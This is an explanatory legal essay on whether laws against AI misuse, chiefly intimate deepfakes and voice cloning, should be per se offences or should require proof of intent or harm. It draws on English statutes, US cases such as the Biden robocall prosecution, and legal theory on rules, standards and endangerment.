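# Per Se Offences versus Proof of Harm in Regulating AI Misuse

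## What per se offences and harm-based offences each require

A per se offence is complete as soon as a person does a banned act with some basic fault, usually by doing it on purpose. The prosecutor need not show that the person wanted to hurt anyone, or that anyone was harmed. A harm-based offence also requires proof that the act caused harm, was likely to cause it, or was meant to cause it. Both designs long predate AI, but the choice between them matters for AI misuse because AI tools let people do certain things cheaply and in private, where motives are hard to see and harm may come late or never. Much of the recent law concerns intimate deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images that appear to show a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act.

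In England and Wales, a man who uses an image tool to turn an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a realistic nude can be convicted even if he shows it to nobody and she never learns of it. This has been a crime since 6 February 2026, when a section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came into force and added section 66E to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The prosecutor must prove that he intentionally created a "purported intimate image" of her (one that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state), that she did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she did. He has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse, but his motive is otherwise irrelevant.

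Suppose Parliament had instead made it an offence to create such an image with the intention of causing distress. The prosecutor would need evidence that the man wanted to upset her, and his secrecy suggests that he did not. If the offence required actual distress, the prosecutor would have none to prove, at least until she found the file.

"Per se" is Latin for "in itself", and lawyers know the phrase mainly from antitrust and drunk-driving law. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, without asking how it affected the market, while they judge many other business agreements by their effects. American traffic lawyers call a fixed blood-alcohol limit a per se limit because a driver over it is guilty without any proof of bad driving.

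### Elements, fault and purpose

The elements of a crime are the facts a prosecutor must prove for a conviction. Some concern what happened: a person did something, in certain circumstances (such as without another person's consent), and, for some crimes, a particular result followed. A crime without a result element is a conduct crime. Perjury is one, since a witness who lies on oath is guilty even if nobody in court believes the lie. Murder is a result crime because the prosecutor must prove that someone died.

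To prove causation in a result crime, the prosecutor must show that the result would not have happened without the defendant's act, and usually also that nobody else's free and deliberate choice intervened. This can be difficult with deepfakes. If someone makes a deepfake of a colleague and another employee finds the file and posts it in the office chat, the maker's lawyer will point out that the colleague's distress follows most directly from the posting.

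Other elements, called fault elements or mens rea, concern the defendant's mind. Intention and knowledge are the familiar ones. Recklessness means, roughly, knowingly taking a risk without good reason, though its exact meaning is disputed. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, argues that a defendant should normally count as reckless only if the belief that the conduct was risky was reasonable, and that this matters most for crimes of endangerment. A purpose element requires a further aim beyond intending the act. The man intended to make the picture, but proving that he did it to humiliate his colleague takes separate evidence.

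Most per se offences include a fault requirement. People sometimes assume that they must be strict liability offences, for which the prosecutor need not prove fault for at least one part of the offence. Driving over the alcohol limit encourages this assumption because the prosecutor does not have to show that the driver knew the reading would be too high. Section 66E, however, requires intention and has a second test about belief in consent, which a court judges on all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the other person agreed. A man who reasonably believed that his colleague had agreed is not guilty, even if the image upsets her.

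Arguments about deepfake law often use "harm" for both intent and damage, so a demand for "proof of harm" may mean proof that the defendant was malicious, that the victim suffered, or both. In describing public law enforcement, the economist Steven Shavell treats whether liability depends on fault and whether it depends on harm having occurred as separate choices. A man may send a deepfake out of spite to a woman who shrugs it off, so that he has intent but does no damage. Another may send one as a joke and, without meaning to, leave the woman unable to go to work. An offence that requires a harmful purpose covers only the first man, while one that requires actual distress, and recklessness about causing it, could cover only the second.

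English law on threats shows how finely a drafter can adjust the elements of an offence. The *Online Safety Act 2023* made it an offence to threaten to share an intimate image. The person making the threat must intend the victim, or someone who knows the victim, to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about whether they will. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was actually afraid.

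### Five designs for one offence

The possible offences can be ranked by how much the prosecutor must prove, from least to most. The table applies each one to the making of an intimate deepfake and gives the likely outcome for the man with the laptop, assuming he acted intentionally and has no defence.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove besides basic fault | The man who shows nobody |
|---|---|---|
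| Act alone | He made the image | Guilty |
| Act plus lack of consent | He made it and she did not consent | Guilty |
| Act plus harmful purpose | He made it in order to alarm, distress or humiliate her | Probably not guilty |
| Act plus likely harm | He made it and this was likely to harm her | Depends on how likely she was to find out |
| Act plus actual harm | He made it and this did harm her | Not guilty while she knows nothing, if "harm" means distress |

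Offences that require only the act, or the act plus lack of consent, are per se offences. The other three designs are harm-based. Calling the five designs a ladder is a simplification, because a drafter can combine them and a harmful purpose is not always easier to prove than actual harm. A victim can testify to her distress, but there may be no evidence of the defendant's aims.

Offences that require only the act are most common where there is no particular victim whose consent could matter. Parliament has added one for software in section 66I of the 2003 Act, headed *Purported intimate image generators*. It covers anyone who builds or modifies a tool meant for producing purported intimate images, or who provides or offers to provide one to others. The basic offence does not refer to a depicted person or to consent. A ban on making any sexual deepfake would also require only the act, so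 it would cover deepfakes that the person shown had asked for, such as a performer's authorised digital double.

The next design makes lack of consent an element of the offence, which distinguishes the colleague from the performer without any inquiry into motive. It also lets the law apply before an image exists. Section 66F, introduced with section 66E, makes it an offence to request a purported intimate image of someone who has not consented to the request, whether or not anyone creates the image.

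The clearest English example of an offence that requires an act plus a harmful purpose is sharing intimate images. Under section 66B(2) of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person commits an offence by intentionally sharing an intimate image, real or apparent, without consent and with the intention of causing the person shown "alarm, distress or humiliation". Section 66B(3) replaces that intention with the purpose of obtaining sexual gratification, for the sharer or for someone else. A statute can therefore require a purpose other than causing harm, since gratification is not itself an injury. The man with the laptop would probably be convicted under an offence of making such images if it were modelled on section 66B(3), but probably not if it were modelled on section 66B(2).

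Likely harm is harder to define. English and American law have no general crime of endangering people without hurting them, as Antony Duff noted in *Criminalizing Endangerment*, although the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, includes an offence of reckless endangerment. Legislatures mostly write the risk into particular crimes. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that even there, the usual reading of risk as a probability does not fit most of the offences. A drafter who writes "likely to cause serious distress" therefore has to decide how likely the distress must be, and whose knowledge to use in judging that. An image is more dangerous to the colleague on a shared office computer than on an encrypted drive, but its maker may believe the opposite.

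The likely-harm design can be split further by whether the conduct actually put anyone in danger. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming the other way, the driver has put someone in danger, which German lawyers call concrete endangerment. If the road is empty, the driving is still dangerous because the driver took the chance, even though nobody was in danger. German law punishes both kinds of risk when the driver is drunk. Driving while unfit carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it actually endangers a person or valuable property.

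Offences that require actual harm are the hardest to prosecute when the harm is slow or hidden, but they are also the ones for which punishment is easiest to justify. Many legal systems use actual harm to raise the penalty rather than to decide guilt. In English law, for example, dangerous driving is an offence by itself, and causing death by dangerous driving is a more serious one.

### What it costs to write a rule and to apply a standard

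The choice depends partly on cost. The standard treatment is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which defines a rule as a law whose content the lawmaker settles before people act, and a standard as a law that leaves some of its content for a court to settle afterwards. "Do not drive above 70 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. The rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out the right number in advance, but the standard costs more to apply each time a court decides a case or a lawyer advises a client.

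Which kind of offence is cheaper depends on how many cases are prosecuted. In an example with invented figures, a legislature can spend £2 million on research, consultation and drafting for a precise ban on making intimate deepfakes without consent, and each prosecution then costs £3,000. Or it can spend £500,000 on a broad offence of "harmful misuse of a person's likeness", and each prosecution costs £8,000 because both sides argue about what is harmful. The ban costs £1.5 million more to create but saves £5,000 a case, so it pays for itself after 300 cases. With 500 cases over the life of the law, the ban costs £3.5 million in total and the broad offence £4.5 million. With 50 cases, the ban costs £2.15 million and the broad offence £900,000.

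A rule suits conduct that is common and fairly uniform, while a standard suits conduct that is rare or varied. Counting only prosecutions understates the value of a rule, because everyone who wonders whether an act is legal has to work out the answer, and a clear rule makes that easier for thousands of people who are never prosecuted. However, precedent slowly turns standards into rules. Once an appeal court has decided that a nude image is a harmful misuse of likeness, later courts need not decide the point again.

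Rules and standards do not correspond exactly to per se and harm-based offences, though. Section 66E is mostly a rule, but its "reasonable excuse" defence is a standard that courts will have to interpret. An offence of causing financial loss above £1,000 would be both harm-based and a rule. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a crude rule that catches harmless people is a fault of that rule rather than of rules in general. The arithmetic above does not account for such mistakes.

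### Acting before harm or waiting for it

Kaplow examines when the lawmaker settles what the law means, whereas Shavell examines when the state should step in. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguishes between preventing an act, penalising the act and penalising the harm it causes. For deepfakes, blocking a nudification tool (software that turns ordinary pictures into intimate deepfakes) would be prevention. Section 66E penalises the act, while an offence requiring proof of distress would apply only once the harm had occurred.

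Whether the state should intervene before harm occurs depends largely on who knows more about the danger. If the state cannot tell which acts are dangerous, it does better to wait for harm, which is evidence that the act was dangerous. If the state knows more than the people acting, earlier intervention looks better. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), compares civil liability with safety regulation and lists this difference in knowledge alongside the chance that wrongdoers cannot pay for the harm, the chance that they never face a claim, and administrative cost.

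A worked example in the 2003 paper shows why penalties for acts can deter people whom penalties for harm cannot. A person gains 50 from an act that has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is worth preventing. If the person is penalised only when harm occurs, the penalty must be at least 500 to offset the gain, so it can deter only someone with at least 500 to lose. If every act is penalised, a penalty of 50 is enough, so anyone with at least 50 to lose can be deterred. This favours per se offences where harm is rare but severe. However, the example assumes that every act is detected, which is unlikely when a man works alone on his laptop. If police caught one offender in ten, the penalty for the act would also have to reach 500.

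One argument for harm-based rules is that checking compliance only after harm occurs costs less. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of restaurants that should install sprinklers. A system costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and a fire does $100,000 of damage. Under a negligence rule, owners install sprinklers because going without would expose them to expected damages of $4,000. If each check for sprinklers costs $500, inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. Checking only after a fire costs an average of $5, because only 1 per cent of restaurants have one. In the model, the negligence rule costs less to enforce even if inspectors visit only some restaurants at random.

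This is a good argument against routine inspection, but it applies only partly to deepfakes, because nobody proposes that police search every laptop. Under either kind of law, an investigation will often start with a complaint or with a phone that police seized for another reason, so waiting for harm saves less than it does with restaurants. The two kinds of law differ once police find the image. If they find it before the colleague has heard of it, they can charge a per se offence at once, but they can charge an offence requiring distress only if they tell her and she suffers it. Shavell also accepts that liability after the fact is much less effective when wrongdoers cannot pay or when causation is hard to establish.

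Legislatures can use both per se and harm-based offences. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and liability has gaps. The model is about accidents, not crimes, but criminal codes often do something similar, with a lesser offence for the act and a more serious one for a bad purpose or result.

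### When it is fair to punish conduct that only risks harm

Easy deterrence is not by itself a reason to punish a defendant who harmed nobody and was never going to. The American philosopher Douglas Husak took up this problem in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995). He calls a crime consummate if committing it always causes harm, as with arson or rape, and nonconsummate if it does not always do so, as with attempts or the possession of burglar's tools.

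The usual liberal view is that the state may punish only conduct that wrongfully harms others. Nonconsummate crimes, which can be committed without causing harm, do not fit this view unless it is extended to conduct that risks harm. Husak thinks some such extension is necessary but that it greatly weakens the limit on what the state may punish. People who drop out of school are arguably more likely to victimise others later, so a state could use the risk of harm to justify making dropping out a crime. Restricting the principle to unreasonable risks helps, but someone must then weigh costs and benefits to decide which risks are unreasonable, and rights were supposed to protect people from that kind of weighing.

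Husak also divides nonconsummate crimes by their structure. A complex crime includes a further wrong in its definition, as when forgery requires altering a document with the purpose of defrauding someone. A simple crime, such as possession of a banned object, is defined by the act alone. Husak says it takes "a great deal of guesswork" to identify the harm a simple offence is meant to prevent. In the terms used here, act plus harmful purpose is usually complex and act alone is often simple. This favours purpose elements, because they put the reason for the crime in the text of the statute, where a court can check the defendant's conduct against it.

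Section 66E is hard to place in this scheme. If the only harm is distress, then making the image merely risks harm and the offence is nonconsummate. But Husak follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, and a person can suffer such a setback without knowing it. If a thief empties a man's savings account, the man is worse off even before he finds out. If a person has an interest in controlling sexual images of herself, then every non-consensual deepfake sets that interest back, and the offence is consummate, as theft is. Much of the disagreement about punishing private creation is about whether people have that interest, which evidence about how often such images leak cannot settle.

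Duff and Marshall offer the most developed defence of offences that catch harmless conduct. They separate two principles that writers since John Stuart Mill have tended to blur. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm. The Harm Prevention Principle gives a reason to criminalise conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct is itself harmful. The offence of driving while unfit through drink satisfies both. The offence of driving over the limit does not satisfy the Harmful Conduct Principle, because a few drivers know, perhaps from tests, that they are perfectly safe slightly above the limit. Calling their driving "abstract endangerment" hides the fact that they endanger nobody.

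They justify convicting safe drivers who exceed the limit by defending the regulation first and the punishment second. The state may regulate driving to prevent harm. Advising people to drink sensibly will not work, since drivers overrate themselves and honestly disagree about what is safe. A fixed limit works better, and if it exempted those who know they are safe, overconfident drivers would use the exemption too. A special licence for people who prove they can drive safely after drinking would still be a regulation, and some of those who broke it would also be harmless. So the best rule will cover some safe drivers. If that rule is legitimate and not too burdensome, citizens ought to obey it, and breaking it is a public wrong that the state has reason to punish.

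Husak is more reluctant and would tolerate such cases only as a practical necessity. Duff and Marshall claim to have shown only a good reason to criminalise, not a decisive one, and a civil penalty may work better.

Duff and Marshall's argument fits the ban on deepfake generators better than the ban on making deepfakes. They use unlicensed gun ownership as an example of conduct that may be safe in a particular case and still fall under a justified regulation. The harm from a generator, like the harm from a gun, depends on what its users choose to do with it. A developer who builds a generator and keeps it securely offline may be in the same position as the careful gun owner. Whether it is fair to convict that developer depends on whether exempting such developers would leave victims less protected, and on how much the ban burdens legitimate work.

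## Checking whether blackmail, defamation, fraud and harassment law already cover the act

A legislature has little reason to create a new offence if existing crimes and civil wrongs cover the conduct, and often they do. Blackmail, fraud and harassment law describe what one person does to another, and the tool rarely matters. But each has an element that some AI cases fail to meet, and they differ in how much harm, if any, someone has to prove.

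### Blackmail

Suppose the man who made the fake nude of his colleague sends it to her and threatens to post it in the office chat unless she pays him £500. In England and Wales this is blackmail under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that he made an "unwarranted demand with menaces", with a view to gain or with intent to cause someone loss. A demand is unwarranted unless he believed both that he had reasonable grounds for it and that the threat was a proper way of reinforcing it. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Theft Act Offences*, a claim to have thought the threat proper will almost never be credible if the threatened act is itself illegal, as posting the picture without her consent would be.

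The crime is complete when he makes the demand, which under the guidance happens once he addresses it to her, even if she never receives it. She does not have to pay or even be afraid, because a threat that he meant to frighten her can count as menaces even if it left her unmoved. Blackmail is therefore a conduct crime with a purpose element, and a demand for money usually proves the purpose. The image can be crude, or one that the man only pretends to have, as long as the threat would influence an ordinary person.

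The case is harder if he demands real nude photographs instead of £500. Section 34 of the Act limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property, but the courts have read "property" broadly. In *Bevans* (1988), a man forced a doctor at gunpoint to inject him with morphine, and the drug counted as property he had gained. The Crown Prosecution Service also treats sexual images as property, citing *Falder* (2018) and *Wilson* (2021), in which the defendants used threats of exposure to obtain more images. But *The continued rise of sextortion and blackmail* (2025), an article by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, argues that a demand for explicit images without money will not normally be blackmail.

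In practice, prosecutors charge such cases and obtain convictions, but the legal basis looks less secure. Falder had pleaded guilty and appealed only against his sentence, so the judges did not have to decide what counts as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the High Court held that a student who read an exam paper in advance had not stolen property, because confidential information is not property under the law of theft. A printed photograph plainly is property, but a file sent by phone is closer to information. If the man demands sex, or that his colleague withdraw a complaint about him, no property is involved on either view. The newer offence of threatening to share an intimate image would still apply, since it does not require a demand, but its maximum sentence is two years.

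The main American federal provision is 18 U.S.C. 875(d). The US Department of Justice's *Overview of Pertinent Provisions* describes it as covering threats to injure a person's property or reputation, made with intent to extort and sent across a state or national border. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the victim paid. The statute refers to "money or other thing of value" rather than "property", which has made sexual demands easier to prosecute. In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), a federal appeals court accepted that a sexual relationship could be a thing of value.

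Few blackmailers are brought to court, even when their conduct clearly meets the elements of the offence. Kingsley Napley cites Sentencing Council figures showing that the Crown Court sentenced only 140 people for blackmail of any kind in 2022. Dorset Police (2026), which covers one largely rural area, answered a *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* by reporting 273 blackmail records from the same year that mentioned "sextortion", meaning blackmail with sexual images. The force did not check the records for relevance, and they do not distinguish fake images from real ones. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too wide to be explained by how the offence is drafted. English courts have jurisdiction over demands sent into the country from abroad, but many of the senders belong to overseas gangs whom the police cannot arrest.

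### Defamation

Defamation law protects reputation, so it applies only once a false statement reaches someone other than its subject. Parliament abolished criminal libel in England and Wales in 2009, so defamation there is now purely a civil matter. Under section 1 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this is a question of fact about the publication's impact, so a claimant cannot succeed merely by showing that the words sound damaging. Lachaux won because the court could infer serious harm from the gravity of the newspapers' allegations, the size of their readership and the likelihood that people who knew him would see them. A claimant suing over a deepfake also has to show who saw it and what they made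 of it.

American law puts more weight on fault. A public official or public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person must usually prove at least negligence. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported that candidates were turning to lawyers over AI attack ads in the month before the midterm elections. A candidate who sues the maker of a deepfake for defamation should find the knowledge requirement unusually easy to meet, because anyone who fabricates footage of a speech knows the speech never happened. Knowledge is harder to prove against someone who reposts the clip, since that person may well have believed it was real.

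In American law, "defamation per se" covers certain accusations, such as having committed a serious crime or being unfit for one's profession, for which a court may presume damage without evidence. The term is unrelated to per se offences. The claimant must still prove that the defendant published a false statement with the required fault. On matters of public concern, the Supreme Court has barred presumed damages unless the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was.

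An openly labelled fake may not be defamatory, because a reasonable viewer learns nothing false from it. In the leading English case, *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a tabloid printed pictures of two soap-opera actors' faces on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article explained that a computer game had used the actors' faces without their permission. The House of Lords rejected the actors' claim, holding that a court must consider the pictures and text together, even though many readers look only at the pictures. On that reasoning, even if a man humiliates his colleague by posting a deepfake of her captioned "AI-generated", he has a good answer to a defamation claim.

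The same problem arises where defamation is a crime. Singapore's offence requires that the publisher intend to harm someone's reputation, or know or have reason to believe that the statement will harm it. Suki, writing as a law student in Singapore, points out that a disclaimer or visibly poor editing lets the defendant deny having had reason to expect harm.

Japan and South Korea also punish defamation as a crime. The maximum prison term is three years in Japan and, for publicly stating a damaging falsehood, five years in South Korea. Courts in both countries treat defamation as an offence of abstract endangerment, so prosecutors need to show only that the statement could lower the victim's reputation, not that it did. The English civil claim therefore requires more proof of harm than the Japanese and Korean crimes. In 2020, when Japan had no deepfake offence, Tokyo police used the defamation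 offence to arrest two men over pornographic videos bearing celebrities' faces.

### Fraud, harassment and impersonation

A criminal who clones a son's voice, rings his mother and asks for £2,000 in bail money commits fraud by false representation under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*. The prosecutor must prove that he dishonestly made a representation he knew was or might be untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. He is guilty even if the mother hangs up at once. A representation to a machine counts, so the offence also covers a cloned voice played to a bank's automated identity check. Suki reaches the same conclusion about Singapore, whose offence of "cheating by personation" does not specify how the offender must pretend to be someone else.

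Like blackmail, however, fraud is limited to gain or loss in money or other property, expressly including intangible property, under section 5 of the *Fraud Act 2006*. It therefore covers tricking someone out of a password in order to empty an account, but not tricking someone out of a vote.

Harassment law has no such limit, but it requires repetition. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant engaged in a course of conduct, which means at least two occasions when there is one victim, and knew or ought to have known that it amounted to harassment. The offence fits well when a man posts a new deepfake of his colleague every week, but not when he posts one and stops. The Act also treats stalking as a more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, if it actually causes the victim to fear violence on at least two occasions, or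 causes serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life.

Singapore's *Protection from Harassment Act* does not require repeated conduct and has two versions of the offence. As Suki explains, section 3 requires that the offender intended to cause harassment, alarm or distress and that the victim suffered it. Section 4 requires only an abusive or insulting communication that was likely to have that effect. Suki argues that this covers many of the fakes that fall outside defamation law, because losing control of one's likeness is distressing even when everyone can see that the video is false.

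England has a partial equivalent for single posts in the false communications offence, which the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences* lists among several created in 2023. The sender must know the message is false and intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to someone likely to encounter it, so someone who posts a faked recording as a joke does not commit this offence.

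English law has no general crime of pretending to be another person, only specific offences such as impersonating a police officer or voting in someone else's name. Some American states go further. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The word "credibly" again makes it unclear whether the law covers labelled fakes, and the purpose requirement excludes satire.

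### Two attempts to use old law

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Joe Biden, telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce the voice with commercial cloning software. The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced the charges in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Kramer eventually faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate.

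Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. According to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message did not give Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. He testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

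Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say which of these points persuaded them. The acquittal does show how a prosecution under a law written for a particular setting can fail over a detail of that setting, here the odd status of one primary. It is poor evidence that proof of harm was the obstacle, because New Hampshire's voter suppression law covers knowing attempts to deter people from voting by deception, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home. An offence of sending a cloned voice without the speaker's consent would have made both legal arguments irrelevant, although a jury that sympathised with the warning might have acquitted anyway.

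Caller identification law covered the same calls more easily. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, imposed a $6 million penalty for 9,581 calls that displayed the number of a local Democratic organiser's household. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) rests on a federal ban on transmitting false caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm. The cloned voice was evidence of that intent, but the violation did not depend on what the calls said, and the penalty would have had no basis if Kramer had displayed his own number.

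It is doubtful that Kramer will ever pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that such penalties are not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a new jury. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so in Kramer's case the deadline is the end of September 2029.

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, and three voters also sued Kramer. All three voters had realised that the call was fake and had voted, but this did not defeat their claims. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a federal telephone statute forbids calling a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, subject to exemptions, and sets damages at $500 a violation. Two New Hampshire election statutes added $1,000 each,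 one for the missing disclosure and one for the false origin. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the $2,500 total to $7,500 for each voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. Of the laws applied to Kramer, the telephone statute is the closest to a per se rule, and the argument about straw polls does not affect it.

The civil result also has a weakness as a test, because Kramer never appeared and the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded. Even a contested claim would have needed proof only on the balance of probabilities. The district judge entered judgment in November 2025 and banned Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

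The Maryland case began in the same month as the robocall, when a recording spread online of what sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks about pupils and staff. The school system put Eiswert on leave, strangers threatened him, and police guarded his home. In April 2024 the police announced that the recording was an AI fake and arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom Eiswert had been investigating over a payment of school money. Prosecutors charged Darien with stalking, theft, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities.

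A year later Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school activities, which means he accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

Existing law produced a conviction here fairly quickly. But the offence protects the running of schools and carries at most six months, so the sentence could not reflect much of what happened to Eiswert. If the target had managed a shop, prosecutors could not have brought that charge. Because the case ended in a plea, no court decided whether making and circulating one fake recording could amount to stalking under Maryland law.

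### Whether existing law is enough

The argument for leaving the law alone is strongest for scams and extortion. Suki thinks generative AI makes cheating more convincing without changing "the nature of the mischief". The Crown Prosecution Service similarly tells English prosecutors, in its *New Social Media Guidelines*, to charge the underlying offence when someone uses social media to commit it. Old offences often carry heavier penalties than new ones, such as 14 years for blackmail compared with two for threatening to share an image. Their decades of case law also spare courts much of the work of settling what a new rule means. A legislature that thinks AI makes an old crime worse can raise the sentence without changing the elements of the offence, as Italy did in 2025.

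Purpose and harm requirements also keep parody, research and clumsy jokes out of the criminal courts without the need for a list of exemptions.

This argument has fared worst with intimate images. When the British government proposed an offence of threatening to disclose such images, it conceded in its factsheet, *Threats to disclose private sexual photographs and films*, that stalking, harassment, malicious communications or blackmail law could already cover many of the threats. It still went ahead, while the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was reviewing the whole field. In its final report, *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Commission found that prosecutors sometimes used general offences where the facts allowed, but that the specific offences covered only two motives and so excluded someone who shared a picture for a laugh, for money or for no particular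 reason. The specific offences also did not cover sharing an altered image such as a deepfake, according to Family Law's *Government to implement Law Commission recommendations to protect victims*.

Coverage under a patchwork of laws can also depend on accidents of wording. In April 2025, *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* (Gotsis, 2025) found that New South Wales law might not prohibit threatening someone in person with a sexual deepfake. The answer depended partly on whether software had altered a real picture or generated a new one, which makes no difference to the victim.

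Even when an old offence fits the act, using it has consequences for victims. Kingsley Napley noted in January 2025 that victims of sexual blackmail did not get the automatic anonymity given to victims of sexual offences, and that the fear of exposure that made them vulnerable to blackmail could also deter them from helping a prosecution. Extending anonymity to blackmail victims would solve this without a new crime. McGlynn and Rackley (2021), in *Policy Briefing on Law Commission Consultation on Intimate Image Abuse*, supported an image offence that did not require proof of specific harm to the victim. This is harder to achieve by amendment, because such an offence would differ in kind from defamation or serious stalking.

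The table applies the five wrongs to five uses of AI. The first four columns follow English law, and the last uses California's impersonation statute because England has no general equivalent. "Partly" means the wrong covers the act only if some further fact is present.

| Act | Blackmail | Defamation (civil) | Fraud | Harassment or stalking | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening to post a fake nude unless the victim pays | Covered | Uncovered | Partly | Partly | Uncovered |
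| Making one call in a relative's cloned voice to ask for money | Uncovered | Uncovered | Covered | Uncovered | Covered |
| Posting a fake racist recording to get a head teacher sacked | Uncovered | Covered | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Telling voters to stay at home in a politician's cloned voice | Uncovered | Partly | Uncovered | Uncovered | Partly |
| Making a fake nude and showing it to nobody | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered | Uncovered |

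Some of the "partly" entries overstate how far the law applies. The blackmailer commits fraud only if he also lies for gain, for instance about having an image. The fake recording could be fraud if its maker wanted the head teacher to lose a salary, which is a financial loss, but that charge would stretch the offence. Harassment in either case requires more than one incident. The politician has a defamation claim only if the call seriously damages his or her reputation, and a message that merely gives bad advice about voting may not.

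Even a bold argument from a prosecutor would not change the bottom row, because each offence requires something more than having a file. Blackmail requires a demand, defamation requires publication, fraud requires a false representation, harassment requires a course of conduct, and impersonation requires pretending to somebody to be someone else. A man who keeps the file to himself has done none of these things.

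## Writing an AI-specific offence that turns on intent or harm

A legislature that finds gaps in its existing law can make the AI-enabled act a separate offence and still require proof of harm. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* has done this for intimate deepfakes of adults since it was signed on 19 May 2025. Publishing such an image without consent is a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of two years, but only if the publisher meant to cause harm or the publication did cause it. Laws in Italy, Ireland and England and a European Union directive also depend on harm, but they differ on whether it must be intended, likely or actual.

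### The elements of the TAKE IT DOWN Act

When the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant used an online service to "knowingly publish a digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate image made or altered with software, AI or other technology, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. The definition covers images made by pasting in a face with an ordinary photo editor as well as those from an image generator. It excludes cartoons and crude fakes, and perhaps a realistic picture with "AI-generated" printed across it.

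The Act does not define "publish". Posting a picture on a website plainly counts, but harassers often send a picture only to the victim, and it is less clear that this counts.

The prosecutor must also prove that the person shown did not consent. Consent must be voluntary and free from deception or pressure, and agreeing to the making of an image is not consent to its publication. The offence also requires that the image not show anything the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. This condition suits leaked photographs better than deepfakes, which show things that never happened. Someone who made a deepfake of a pornographic performer might argue that she had already exposed the same body for money. The wording leaves room for that argument, although the better answer is that she never exposed the scene in the fake.

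The offence excludes images that depict a matter of public concern. With real pictures, this exclusion protects a newspaper that publishes evidence of a politician's misconduct. An invented sex scene is not such evidence, so the exclusion should rarely help the maker of a deepfake, except perhaps one who can present the image as political satire.

To satisfy the harm element, the prosecutor must prove either that the publisher intended to cause harm or that the publication caused harm, "including psychological, financial, or reputational harm", to the person shown. The harm need not be serious, and the text does not require the publisher to have foreseen it. The offence therefore covers someone who posts a deepfake out of spite, as well as someone who posts one as a joke and causes distress.

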